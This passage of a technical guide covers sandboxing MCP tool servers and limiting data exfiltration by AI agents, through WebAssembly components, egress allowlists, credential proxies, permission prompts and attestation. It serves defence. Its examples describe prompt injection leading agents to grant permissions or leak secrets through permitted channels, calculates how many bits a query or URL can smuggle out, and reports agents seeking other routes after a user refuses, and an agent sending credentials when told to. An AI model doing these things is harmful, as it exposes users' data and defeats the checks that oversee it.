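The model can weaken this protection by changing the permissions itself. Wassette gives the agent built-in tools for granting access, and the launch post suggests that users tell a stuck agent "please fix the permission errors". A model that follows an injected instruction could grant a component access to an attacker's site. The host's approval prompt might stop this, but most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues examined had no such prompt. Microsoft's *Releases* describes a better protection, the `--disable-builtin-tools` option, which withholds from the model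 the tools for loading components and granting permissions. The user then does both from the command line.

Microsoft's pages give different impressions of how ready Wassette is. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes it as actively developed and used by Microsoft, but the project's front page, which GitPedia's *Wassette* copied on 20 June 2026, warns that it is "not production ready yet" and may change significantly. The warning is the better guide for anyone with confidential data, because the FAQ also tells users to test Wassette thoroughly themselves.

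Microsoft published at least seven releases of Wassette between August 2025 and 4 February 2026, when it released version 0.4.0. That version was still the newest on 20 June. Good First Issue's *Microsoft repositories*, a list from August 2026, dates the last change to the code to 3 June. Some of the list's entries were probably months old, because it gives a date in May for Visual Studio Code, which Microsoft changes almost every day. Work on Wassette therefore continued at least until June, but the pace since then is unclear.

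### wasmcp and Spin

Wassette loads components into a running server, whereas wasmcp builds the whole MCP server as a component. A developer writes the tools, and wasmcp joins them to ready-made components that handle MCP messages (McDonald, 2025, *Build MCP Servers with Wasmcp and Spin*). The tools can be in different languages. McDonald combines a Rust calculator with Python text functions in one server. Each part has its own memory and can reach the others only through declared interfaces.

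Spin, an open-source framework for running WebAssembly applications, can then run the server. The `allowed_outbound_hosts` line in its configuration file lists the network hosts that a component may contact, and `allowed_outbound_hosts = []` permits none. Whoever packages the server normally writes this file, so a user who runs a stranger's server should check that line or write their own configuration.

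It can be hard to tell from the joined server which part needs which power. To run the calculator locally with Wasmtime, McDonald turns on the HTTP and key-value interfaces, although adding two numbers needs neither. The message-handling parts probably need both, since the same server can answer over HTTP and keep session data in a key-value store. A host that wants to check the calculator's imports should therefore do so before joining it to anything else. It should also give the finished server an empty store for each call, or none if the server works without one. MCP removed sessions in July 2026, so there is one less reason to have a store.

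mcp.run, an earlier service from the software company Dylibso, asked for consent at installation. Vacchi, in *Running MCP Tools Securely*, describes an installation page that listed every power a tool would get, which the user had to accept and could sometimes narrow. One of its tools ran Python code with access to neither the internet nor files.

### Cloudflare's dynamic Workers

The same principle works for JavaScript. Cloudflare lets developers run small programs called Workers on its servers. A dynamic Worker runs code that the developer's application supplies at runtime, such as a program a model has just written. Each one runs in an isolate, a separate instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome.

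The application controls what the new Worker can reach. In this example, `toolCode` holds the untrusted program and `chatReader` is an object whose only function returns recent messages from a chat room.

```js
const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  globalOutbound: null,
  env: { CHAT: chatReader },
  mainModule: "tool.js",
  modules: { "tool.js": toolCode },
  compatibilityDate: "2026-11-01",
});
```

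Setting `globalOutbound` to `null` blocks the network, and any attempt to connect raises an error. This setting is necessary because a dynamic Worker can make outside requests by default, as Alchemy's *Worker Loader* notes. The `env` line lists the bindings, which are references to the services the Worker may use. Cloudflare's *Egress control* recommends this combination as the most secure design.

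A binding can open a hole in the sandbox, just as an import can. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta give a Worker a chat-room object that can post messages. A malicious program could use the object to send private data to everyone in the room, even with the network blocked. The object in the code above avoids this because it can only read. Varda and colleagues argue that it is easier to leave a function out of such an object than to write a filter that understands every web request a program might make.

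Dynamic Workers suit a company that runs an agent service better than someone running a tool server on a laptop. They run on Cloudflare's computers, so the user has to trust Cloudflare with the data. They work best with JavaScript because Python and WebAssembly code takes longer to load. Dynamic Workers were in open beta when Cloudflare published the article.

### Hardened JavaScript

Hardened JavaScript confines code within a single JavaScript process, so it can run on the user's own machine. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, helped design it. Ordinary JavaScript code can use anything in its global object, which in a browser includes the `fetch` function for web requests. It can also alter built-in objects that the rest of the program relies on. Hardened JavaScript's `lockdown` function freezes those objects so that one piece of code can't use them to tamper with another.

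The host then runs the tool's code in a compartment with its own global object, which contains the basic features of the language and whatever the host adds. If the host doesn't add `fetch` or any other function that reaches the network, the code can't make a web request. The host could instead add a single function that returns the text of one document.

The host has to write the functions it gives a tool carefully, because they run with the host's powers. If a function that should return one document accepts any file path, the tool can use it to read any file the host can read. Pydantic's *Security Model* describes the same arrangement in Monty, a sandbox for Python code, where functions that the host passes in run outside the sandbox.

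A compartment also provides weaker isolation than a separate process. Code in an endless loop can freeze the host, and a flaw in the JavaScript engine could expose the host's memory. Some existing packages fail because they try to change the built-in objects that `lockdown` has frozen. Compartments are useful for limiting each package inside a tool, but a third-party tool server should also run in a process sandbox or container.

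### Speed and memory

Cloudflare says isolates start much faster than containers. Microsoft describes Wassette as fast to start and lighter than containers but gives no figures. The table compares Cloudflare's figures with the previous section's figures for containers and microVMs.

| Runtime | Start-up | Memory | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 isolate | A few milliseconds | A few megabytes | Cloudflare's round figures |
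| Typical container | Hundreds of milliseconds | Hundreds of megabytes | Cloudflare's round figures |
| AgentBox, which uses Docker | 90 to 430 ms added before a server is ready | No figure | Measurements by Bühler and colleagues |
| MicroVM | About 100 ms | 50 to 100 MB | Rough figure for Firecracker; Stacklok's memory estimate |

Cloudflare's memory figure for containers is probably too high for a small tool, because the program inside a container uses most of the container's memory. The difference in start-up time is more believable, since the AgentBox measurements fall in the range Cloudflare gives for containers. The main benefit of a faster start is that it makes it practical to use a fresh instance for every call. Varda and colleagues observe that slow start-up tempts developers to reuse one container for several tasks, which weakens security.

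Components can also be small to download. McDonald reports complete servers of less than 1 MB. Components written in Python or JavaScript are usually larger because they have to include an interpreter.

### Rebuilding tools and trusting the runtime

An existing tool server won't run as a component without changes. Microsoft says developers have to rewrite MCP servers as sets of functions to run them in Wassette. This is a short job for a unit converter, especially with a coding agent. It is much harder for a tool that depends on C libraries, because someone has to compile each library for WebAssembly first.

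Tools that start other programs are harder still, because WASI has no interface for doing so. The file converter described earlier runs LibreOffice as a subprocess, so its author would have to replace LibreOffice with a library or move the tool to a container. Language support is improving. According to Spin's 4.0 announcement, Go developers can use the standard Go tools instead of TinyGo, a separate compiler. A container is still the practical choice for most published servers, while components make most sense for new closed tools and small ones that are easy to port.

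The user also has to trust the runtime. WASI describes its sandboxing as stronger than typical process isolation. That is fair when compared with a program that starts with all the user's permissions, but a bug in the runtime can still let a component escape. In April 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed 12 security flaws, two of which could allow an escape (Crichton, 2026, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09*). Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the team found a significant set of flaws in three weeks with the help of language models. Attackers can use the same method, so an outdated runtime is a growing risk.

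Wassette 0.4.0 contains Wasmtime 38.0.4, and none of the April fixes were for version 38. The two escapes need unusual conditions. One affects only ARM processors, and JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* notes that the default settings prevent it. The other requires Winch, an alternative compiler. Even so, Wassette users should look for a newer release or build it with a patched runtime.

V8 has a similar problem. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. They say Cloudflare adds a second sandbox and installs V8's security fixes within hours. If Wassette's tools don't need network access, a user can add a second barrier by running Wassette in a container without it. Microsoft is also developing Hyperlight Wasm, which runs WebAssembly programs inside a microVM, though heise online's *Hyperlight meets WebAssembly* describes it as experimental.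 With either arrangement, a malicious component would need to break through both barriers to reach the network.

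## Narrow the channel for tools that must reach outside

Tools for search, email, web fetching, browsing or connecting to a single service need outside access, so no sandbox can block it without breaking them. The host can still limit who receives data from the tool and how much the tool can send. Limiting the recipients usually matters more, because many secrets are short enough to get through even a tight limit on volume.

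### How much a narrow channel can carry

A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information. A standard keyboard produces 95 printable symbols, counting the space, so each character of a search query can carry log₂ 95, or about 6.57, bits. A 100-character query can carry about 657 bits. A strong 256-bit encryption key fits in 39 characters, so one such query has room for two.

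These are upper limits, and only a program that encodes its data efficiently will approach them. Ordinary words carry much less data per character, but a query that contains a patient's name and diagnosis is a leak even without encoding.

Shortening the queries doesn't help much. A 20-character query carries 131 bits, so two queries are enough to send the key. A limit of one query a minute delays the second by a minute. Even a limit of 38 characters for the whole task would leak all but about 6 bits of the key, and an attacker could find those by trying about 80 possibilities.

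Limits on length and rate work much better against bulk theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends rate limits, quotas and fixed formats to protect a model's weights, the very large files of numbers that make up a language model. Sending out even one gigabyte would take about 12 million 100-character queries, or 141 days at one per second, and someone would probably notice.

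Limiting the choice of messages is more effective for small secrets. If a fetch tool can open only 1,024 permitted pages, each fetch carries 10 bits to anyone who can see the requests, and the same key takes 26 fetches. With 32 pages, it takes 52. If the host also refuses to fetch a page twice, 32 pages can carry at most about 119 bits, even if the agent encodes data in the order of its fetches. This rule hardly affects the set of 1,024 pages, since 26 different pages are still enough to send the key. Capping the number of fetches limits the leak from either set. Three fetches from 32 pages carry about 15 bits.

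A narrow channel is safe only for secrets larger than its total capacity. Fifteen bits is too little for a key, but one bit is enough to reveal whether a company will accept a takeover offer. If the server can store data between tasks, the total must include the bits it can send during later tasks.

Some companies instead scan outgoing text for secrets. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that such filters look for known or forbidden content, and will pass a message with a key encoded in its spacing. The filters are useful for catching accidents, such as a password pasted into a search box.

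The measures below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, and a host can combine them. A local index is stronger than its position in the list suggests when it contains the answer, but often it won't.

| Measure | Tools it suits | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| The host sends and the tool only drafts | Email, comments, posts | Data in the text, to the chosen recipient |
| Fix the recipient or account | Email, single-service connectors | Data, to everyone who can see that inbox or account |
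| Egress allowlist | Connectors, fetching from known sites | Anything the permitted destinations accept |
| Attach credentials outside the sandbox | Connectors | Data, but not the credential |
| Search a local index | Search | Nothing, unless the host falls back on live search |
| Fetch only addresses the user supplied | Fetch | The choice among those addresses |
| Ask the user | Any | Whatever the user approves, and whatever the server adds afterwards |

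### Let the host do the sending

In September 2025, a developer published an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server for sending email through the delivery service Postmark, which had no connection with the package. The security company Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 contained one added line that secretly sent the developer a copy of every email by BCC.

Koi reports about 1,500 downloads a week. Its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is much less certain, because it rests on guesses about how many copies were in use and how much mail each sent. The package appeared on 15 September and turned malicious on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), so users had little time to judge it, although Postmark and Koi both describe a developer who built up trust over 15 harmless versions.

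Filtering by destination would not have stopped the theft. The server had to connect to Postmark to do its job, and the instruction to copy the developer went over the same connection. Postmark's servers then delivered the copy. Pinning an earlier version would have protected existing users from the update, but someone who first installed the package on 18 September would have pinned the malicious version.

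The best remedy is to separate writing a message from sending it. The tool server runs without network access and returns a draft as an ordinary result. The host's own mail code then sends the draft to the recipient the user specified and ignores every other address field. It sends plain text so that the message can't load anything from the web when opened. The extra line in `postmark-mcp` would have had no effect under this arrangement.

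A tool server can also leave sending to the user's mail program. In May, Google (2026) opened a public preview of an MCP server for Workspace, its office software. According to Drag, which sells a competing product, the Gmail tools that Google documented as of October could write drafts but not send them. The user checks the draft in Gmail and presses Send.

The same separation works for changes to a software project. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the security design of Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents on code stored with GitHub. The agent can read the project but holds no credentials and can't change anything. It saves its proposed changes as files, which a separate job with narrow permissions then checks. According to GitHub's site for Agentic Workflows, that job applies only the kinds of changes that the workflow's author declared. InfoQ (2026) lists pull requests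 and issue comments as examples of these kinds. On a public project, the job has to check the text of a comment as well as the type of change.

### Fix the recipient or the account

Some jobs run when nobody is there to press Send. If an agent emails a sales report to the same manager every night, the host can leave the recipient out of the tool's arguments and fill it in from a setting that the model can't change.

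A server that sends mail itself can ignore that setting, as `postmark-mcp` could have done. Something outside the server has to enforce it, such as the host's mail code, a proxy that reads the messages, or a rule at the mail provider.

A connector can be restricted similarly by fixing which account it uses and limiting what that account can reach. For example, an issue-tracker connector could use an account with access to only one private project, so that neither the model nor the server can post anywhere else.

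Knowing who can see an action's result helps in deciding whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting for people with sensitive data, and advises company administrators on which connected apps to permit alongside it. It rates reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to one, and recommends against allowing a write, even in a trusted app, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the effect. This rule would allow adding a note to a private folder but not inviting an outside guest to a meeting.

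Data can still leak when a tool can send messages only to a fixed recipient. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that could leak data to an attacker through messages the agent sent to the user's own inbox.

### Use an egress allowlist, and read each entry broadly

An egress allowlist is a list of the only network destinations a program may contact. Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?* shows how to set one for each MCP server in ToolHive, which runs the server in a container and sends its traffic through a proxy. A profile for a currency converter could look like this:

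```json
{
  "network": {
    "outbound": {
      "allow_host": ["api.example.com"],
      "allow_port": [443],
      "insecure_allow_all": false
    }
  }
}
```

Stacklok tested the method on a web-fetch server that could contact only `stacklok.com`. The proxy logged a successful connection when the agent requested a page from that site and a refusal when it requested one from `anthropic.com`.

Stacklok suggests finding out which destinations a server needs by blocking everything and reading the refused requests in the log. This is a good way to start, provided you use made-up data and look up each destination before allowing it. A malicious server's attempt to reach its author will appear in the same log as its legitimate requests.

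An entry that begins with a dot, such as `.github.com`, allows every subdomain. ToolHive's default profile for the GitHub server has two such entries. The preset list that OpenAI offers Codex cloud users is much broader, with about 70 domains that programmers commonly need, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. Anyone can open an account and publish files on several of the listed sites.

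The breadth matters because the proxy in Stacklok's example records only the name of the site and the port. It cannot read the rest of an encrypted request, including the page, the account and any uploaded file, so a tool allowed to reach a destination can use everything that destination offers.

Data left Claude Cowork through a service that its allowlist correctly permitted. Anthropic had treated the list as a filter on destinations, but concluded that each entry is better understood as a "capability grant", since an attacker can try to use any function available at a permitted domain. A domain name is a much less precise grant than a KeyKOS key, which named one object and could be limited to reading. One domain can offer hundreds of functions, and the service's owner can add more at any time.

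A proxy that can decrypt the traffic can filter it more selectively, for example by HTTP method. OpenAI lets Codex users allow only the three methods meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads. A request can still carry a 39-character key in its URL, so this restriction limits how much data can leave in one request but doesn't protect small secrets.

Browsers are the hardest tools to limit this way. One page may load scripts, images and fonts from a dozen domains, and blocking some of them can stop the page from working. Typing in a form, following a link or scrolling can send data. A plain fetch tool or a connector is the better choice where it can do the job. If the job needs a browser, the host can allow only the sites that the job requires. It can also start the browser with a fresh profile that has no saved logins, so that the browser can't act in the user's accounts.

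### Attach credentials outside the sandbox

A connector usually needs a key to the user's account. If the key is inside the sandbox, the server can send it out through any permitted channel, because it fits in a small part of one request. The host can instead keep the key in a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds it to the server's requests on their way to the service.

The proxy should also remove any credential that the server supplies. Every request then goes to the user's own account, which blocks many of the functions that an allowlist entry would otherwise permit. The server can still misuse that account while it runs, so that account's key should cover only what the tool needs. For example, a tool that reports on open issues doesn't need permission to create them.

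Anthropic's Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain. Its virtual machine gets only a token with reduced permissions for that session, and an administrator can cancel the token without affecting the user's own login.

The drawback of this method is that the proxy has to decrypt each request to add the key. The server must therefore accept the proxy's certificate, which some programs reject. The proxy also handles every credential and document that passes through it. A bug in it could do more damage than a bug in one tool, so an established proxy is safer than one written for the purpose.

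### Search a copy instead of the live web

A search tool that searches a copy stored on the user's machine sends no queries to anyone. This works well for software documentation, legislation, an encyclopaedia or a company's own files. Downloading the material in advance, as with the currency converter's exchange rates, makes the tool a closed one. The tool can't answer questions about anything published after the download, such as this morning's news.

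A larger index has to be stored on someone else's computers. When a user turns on Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of pages, and no live requests leave OpenAI's network. OpenAI still receives the queries, but it already has the conversation they came from, so no new party learns anything. For local tasks, OpenAI's programming agent Codex also searches a stored index by default, according to the company's *Config basics*.

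Users may have to give up a lot in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode. It disables deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and search results can be old or missing. Even with these limits, OpenAI doesn't promise that data can't leak, because it may still get out through connected apps. Stored pages can also contain injected instructions, which may make the answer wrong.

If the local copy doesn't have the answer, the host shouldn't silently send the same query to a live search engine. It could instead ask the user to write a new one, since the model's query may contain details from a private document.

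### Fetch only addresses that the user supplied

A fetch tool is most dangerous when the model can compose the address, because the address can then contain anything the model has read. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or search results. The tool also limits addresses to 250 characters and lets developers cap the number of fetches, though there is no cap by default.

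The rule once allowed the tool to open links on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic removed that permission after Ayush Paul showed that it could leak personal details, as Willison (2026) reports.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the fetch tool also accepts addresses found in the results of a developer's own tools. This is too permissive for a host that runs third-party servers. A confined PDF reader has no network access, but it could return an address that contains part of the document, and the fetch tool would accept it. The host should accept addresses only from the user and from a search service it trusts.

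OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a less restrictive approach. OpenAI's crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, builds an index of addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT can open an indexed address automatically, since it is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. If an address is not in the index, ChatGPT tries another site or shows a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites partly because a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere. A proxy that checks every connection would block that redirect, which a check on only the original link would miss.

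The agent can still leak information by choosing which indexed page to open, as the security blog Embrace The Red notes in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The blog suggests saving pages for a few minutes and blocking repeat visits. By the earlier arithmetic, those steps help if the attacker has a few dozen pages in the index but do little if the attacker has thousands.

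The agent has much less choice when the addresses come from the user. If the user pastes in three and the agent may open each at most once, there are only 16 possible sequences, including opening none, which is 4 bits. The host can reduce this to zero by fetching all three pages before the model reads anything private.

Users can also be tricked into supplying a harmful address. In a February 2026 test, a colleague's email persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste a prompt into Claude that included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The request didn't look suspicious because it came from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

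### Ask the user rarely, and show what would leave

Asking the user comes last because people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 97% by August 2026. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless.

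The August article also reports a more direct test, in which a research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose on a test project than with their own files, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative. But the decline during sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

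*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

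*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents either asked for permission very often or used an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the August study, far more than the testers did. In an earlier evaluation, however, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, so it is useful alongside a network limit but a poor replacement for one.

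Neither a person nor an automatic reviewer would have caught `postmark-mcp` by looking at the tool call. The call contained the recipient and text the user expected, and the server added the hidden copy afterwards. Approval can control only the calls the model makes, so it suits a trusted tool better than one from an unknown developer.

Users do seem to pay more attention to better questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must come from plans rejected for reasons unrelated to safety, but it shows that users read plans. A host could therefore ask once, at the start of a task, which services the agent may contact, and enforce the answer with an allowlist.

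When the host has to ask the user during a task, it should show what data would be sent and to whom. OpenAI checks outgoing requests for information from the conversation. In the rare cases where the check finds some, ChatGPT either blocks the request or shows the user exactly what it would send. The manager who asked about redundancy law could answer "Send the name Maria Keller to this search provider?" much more easily than "Allow web search?" *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a review screen that explained an action's consequences. People who used the screen decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions than people who saw a detailed log, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

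The host also has to enforce a refusal beyond the request that prompted it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. If the manager refuses to send the name to one search provider, the host should keep the name out of requests to the others too, or turn off live search for the rest of the task.

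## Decide what to send to a server that someone else hosts

An allowlist can determine which service receives the user's data, but not what the service does with it. A hosted tool server runs on a machine that its operator controls, so no sandbox on the user's side can confine what happens to a call's arguments once they arrive. This is true even of a unit converter, which would be easy to confine on the user's own computer.

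| Before the call, the user decides | After the call arrives, the operator decides |
|---|---|
| Which text and files go into the arguments | Whether to log or store them, and for how long |
| Which account makes the call | Which employees can read them |
| What the account's token allows | Which other companies receive them |
| Whether to use the server again | Which version of the code handles the next call |

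The host can enforce the user's decisions because every call passes through it, but the user usually can't see what the server's operator decides. In October 2026, for example, MCP's maintainers disclosed five security flaws in the official TypeScript library. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), one flaw could send a client's responses to a different client, and another made servers accept tokens meant for a different service. To fix three of the five, developers have to change their own code or settings as well as install the update. Someone who uses a hosted server can't tell whether its operator has done both. Local servers that use the standard streams didn't have these flaws.

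### How many remote servers exist, and who hosts them

Censys counted more than 21,000 reachable MCP servers in May 2026. Trend Micro's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* reports that the number of exposed servers nearly tripled within a few months.

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, studied who hosts remote MCP servers. The paper was published in September 2026, but its data are from June 2025 and may no longer describe the market well. Sohail tried 179 addresses from two public registries and reached 76 servers, 65 of them on Cloudflare's network. That share is probably too high for remote servers in general, because 150 of the addresses came from one registry, Smithery, which hosted all 56 of its reachable servers under its own domain. At least nine of the 20 servers reached through the other registry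 were also on Cloudflare's network.

These records show where a connection arrives, which may be a relay in front of the operator's own machine, so they don't show who runs the code. They suggest that a second company often handles the traffic, so a user who asks an operator about privacy should ask about that company too.

Estimates of how many servers lack a login vary widely:

| Source | Date of data | Servers measured | Servers that needed no login |
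|---|---|---|---|
| Sohail | June 2025 | 76 reachable servers from two registries | 7 (9%) |
| Fudan University, as reported in Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28* (2026) | May 2026 | 7,973 reachable remote servers | 40.55% |
| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | 464 servers found through 11 sources | 106 (23%) |

Padilla counted only servers that completed MCP's opening handshake without a credential. In Sohail's sample, 63 of the 76 servers required a login before completing the handshake, so Padilla's method would have missed most of the sample. The 23% is therefore probably too high for remote servers as a whole. The same problem affects Padilla's best-known figure, that 380 of 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant an application limited access to an account. Some of those servers used other credentials, such as API keys.

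A login keeps strangers from using the server, which matters if it stores customers' data, but it doesn't limit what the operator can do. It also keeps out independent reviewers. Sohail could scan the tool descriptions of only the seven servers that didn't require a login, and found no malicious instructions in those descriptions.

Padilla found 68 reportable vulnerabilities in the 414 tested servers, including some that let an outsider send commands to the server's database. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable three days later. Some may have been temporarily offline, but users can't rely on an operator's promise to delete data in 30 days if the operator may disappear within days.

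### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald, a German web-hosting company, ran an MCP server that let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. In November 2026, the company disclosed that an attacker had broken in through this server and compromised 56 customer projects.

KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) summarises the company's own description of the attack. The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, then acted like an ordinary customer for several days. On 27 October he registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and switched the server off.

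The attacker stole session tokens, which show a service that someone has already logged in. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) explains that a thief with such a token needs neither the password nor the second login step. Each token carried the customer's full rights, so it gave access to every project the customer could reach.

Mittwald cancelled all the tokens and said it had found no sign that anyone had published customer data. It planned to tell each affected customer whether the attacker had retrieved their files, databases or mailboxes. By 13 November, it had not explained the flaw and the MCP server was still offline. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that the flaw could have been in Mittwald's code or in an open-source MCP library. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI, because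 some steps were only seconds apart, but an ordinary script can work that fast.

Mittwald's customers had chosen an established company, and no sandbox on their own computers would have helped them, but narrower tokens would have. A token limited to one project would have given the attacker access only to that project, and a read-only token would have prevented changes. Short-lived tokens would have helped less, because the attacker had eight days to collect new ones as customers connected. Short expiry times would mainly have protected customers who used the server once and then stopped.

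The damage could also spread beyond Mittwald. The company told anyone who had used the server since 27 October to replace the credentials stored in their projects, including those for databases, email accounts and outside services.

### Run the code, send less, or rely on a contract

You can apply the earlier test for confinement only if you run the server's code locally. Some operators publish their code, and others may supply a container image if a customer asks. Running the code locally doesn't work if the tool depends on a database or language model that the operator won't share.

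Sending less also guarantees that the server's operator can't leak the data the host withholds. The host can replace each name with a label such as "Party A", keep the list of names on the user's computer, and restore them in the answer. It should replace the names after the model has written the arguments, since the model may include a name that the task doesn't need.

The remaining text can still identify someone. A clause about the only nuclear power station in Slovenia identifies the plant without naming it. The operator can also combine calls from the same account, so sending a contract one clause at a time gives little protection if the user eventually sends every clause.

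A token controls what the server can fetch or change in the user's accounts, but not what it does with data it already has. Sending one document is therefore safer than giving the server a token for the folder that contains it. Any token the server does need should be as narrow and short-lived as the job allows.

A contract can require the operator to delete data, name the companies it shares data with, and report breaches. It gives the user a claim for damages and the operator a reason to be careful, but it doesn't prevent a leak, and the user may never learn of one. An audit lets an outsider inspect the operator's systems, but it covers only what the auditor saw at the time. Both work better with an established company than with an anonymous developer who has nothing to lose.

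### Changes after approval

A user can pin a local server to one version but cannot pin a hosted one, because its operator can change the code between two calls and keep the same address, name and tools.

The host can detect some changes by saving the tool list when the user approves the server and comparing it with later lists. Padilla's scanner similarly requests the list twice and flags any unannounced change in a tool's name or arguments. Comparing lists would reveal a new argument for the user's email address in a translation tool, but not new server code that saves every translated document, because that code wouldn't change the list.

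### What hardware attestation proves

Hardware attestation can reveal a change in the code itself. It relies on an enclave, a protected area of memory that the rest of the computer can't read, including the operator's own administrators. In some designs the enclave is a whole virtual machine. The details vary between processors, but the process usually works like this:

1. The operator starts the tool server in an enclave. As the program loads, the hardware computes its measurement, a long number that would change if anyone altered the code.
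2. The user's host sends a random number, which stops the operator from reusing an old report.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in the enclave. It asks the hardware for a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a fingerprint of the public key.
4. The hardware signs the report with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
5. The host checks the signature, the random number and the public key's fingerprint, and confirms that the processor has its security updates. It then compares the measurement with the one it expects.
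6. If everything matches, the host encrypts the arguments with the public key. The operator's other software can pass the message to the enclave but can't read it.

The expected measurement has to come from someone who has examined the code. The user can get it from an auditor, or compute it from published source code if that code always builds into exactly the same program. If the measurement comes only from the operator and nobody has read the code, a match shows only that the operator is running the program it chose.

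Attestation therefore proves which code is running, but not that the code keeps data confidential. A program that emails every contract to its author also has a measurement, and the hardware will sign an accurate report of it. The KeyKOS factory, by contrast, could check a program's connections without knowing what the code did.

An operator could combine the two to get something close to a KeyKOS factory running on someone else's computer. The enclave could contain a small launcher that runs the tool without network access, returns the result only to the caller, and deletes everything afterwards. The auditor would have to read the launcher and whatever else enforces those limits, but not the tool, so the tool's author could keep its code secret.

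Even then, the user has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware. Researchers have broken several enclave designs, in some cases through physical access to the machine, which an operator or its hosting company has. The measurement also may not cover code that the program downloads after it starts. If the program sends the arguments to an outside model provider, the enclave no longer protects them.

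An update changes the measurement, so the host rejects the new version until someone has reviewed it. This prevents silent changes but delays security fixes.

### Attested tool-server admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an addition to MCP in which the server publishes a short signed document. The document gives the server's identity, publisher, version, and the most sensitive class of data it may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted". "Attested" has a different sense here, since the proposal involves no enclave and no measurement of the running code.

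The host keeps a list of signing keys it trusts and the classes of data each key may approve. Before the first tool call, it fetches the document and checks the signature. It also checks that the key has not expired and may approve the class in the document, and that this class is high enough for the task. If the document names sites, the server must be on one of them. In strict mode, the host refuses a server that fails any check, while in permissive mode it only warns.

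The host also keeps its own list of allowed tools for each server. Metere wanted an agent to use Google's Gmail server to search and draft messages without being able to delete a mailbox. If injected text causes the model to request a deletion tool, the host blocks the request before sending anything to the server.

The signature proves that the holder of a trusted key vouched for the server. The signed document gives a version number but no hash of the code, so it can't prove which code the server runs. An operator could start saving every argument the server receives, and the same document would still pass. Metere acknowledges that the scheme doesn't stop an approved server from misbehaving within its allowed tools, and leaves later changes to separate monitoring. The document has no expiry date, and the scheme has no online way to revoke a compromised key. Metere lists both as future work.

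Metere, whose company Enclawed distributes the software, tested it with a language model acting as the attacker. The model produced 27,025 variations on tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the software rejected them all. This is good evidence that the checks work as written, but it isn't surprising, because the software accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. A separate set of attacks was more informative because it exposed a weakness in how the software checks which site a document came from, which Metere then fixed. None of the tests covered an operator who has a valid document but misuses the data.

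The scheme is most useful to a company that wants to keep its agents from sending confidential files to unapproved servers, though someone still has to decide which operators to approve. Google's Gmail server doesn't publish such a document, so Metere's software relies on a locally signed file and the list of allowed tools instead.

### Example: a hosted contract-review tool

Suppose a furniture maker receives a 40-page supply agreement from a retailer and wants to know which terms are unusual. A start-up offers a hosted MCP server that compares clauses with those in thousands of other agreements. During setup, the start-up asks for access to the furniture maker's cloud drive.

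The manager first asks what the server would add. The agent's model can already explain the agreement without involving a new company. Only the comparison needs the start-up's collection. The manager asks for a copy to run locally, but the start-up refuses because the collection is its main asset.

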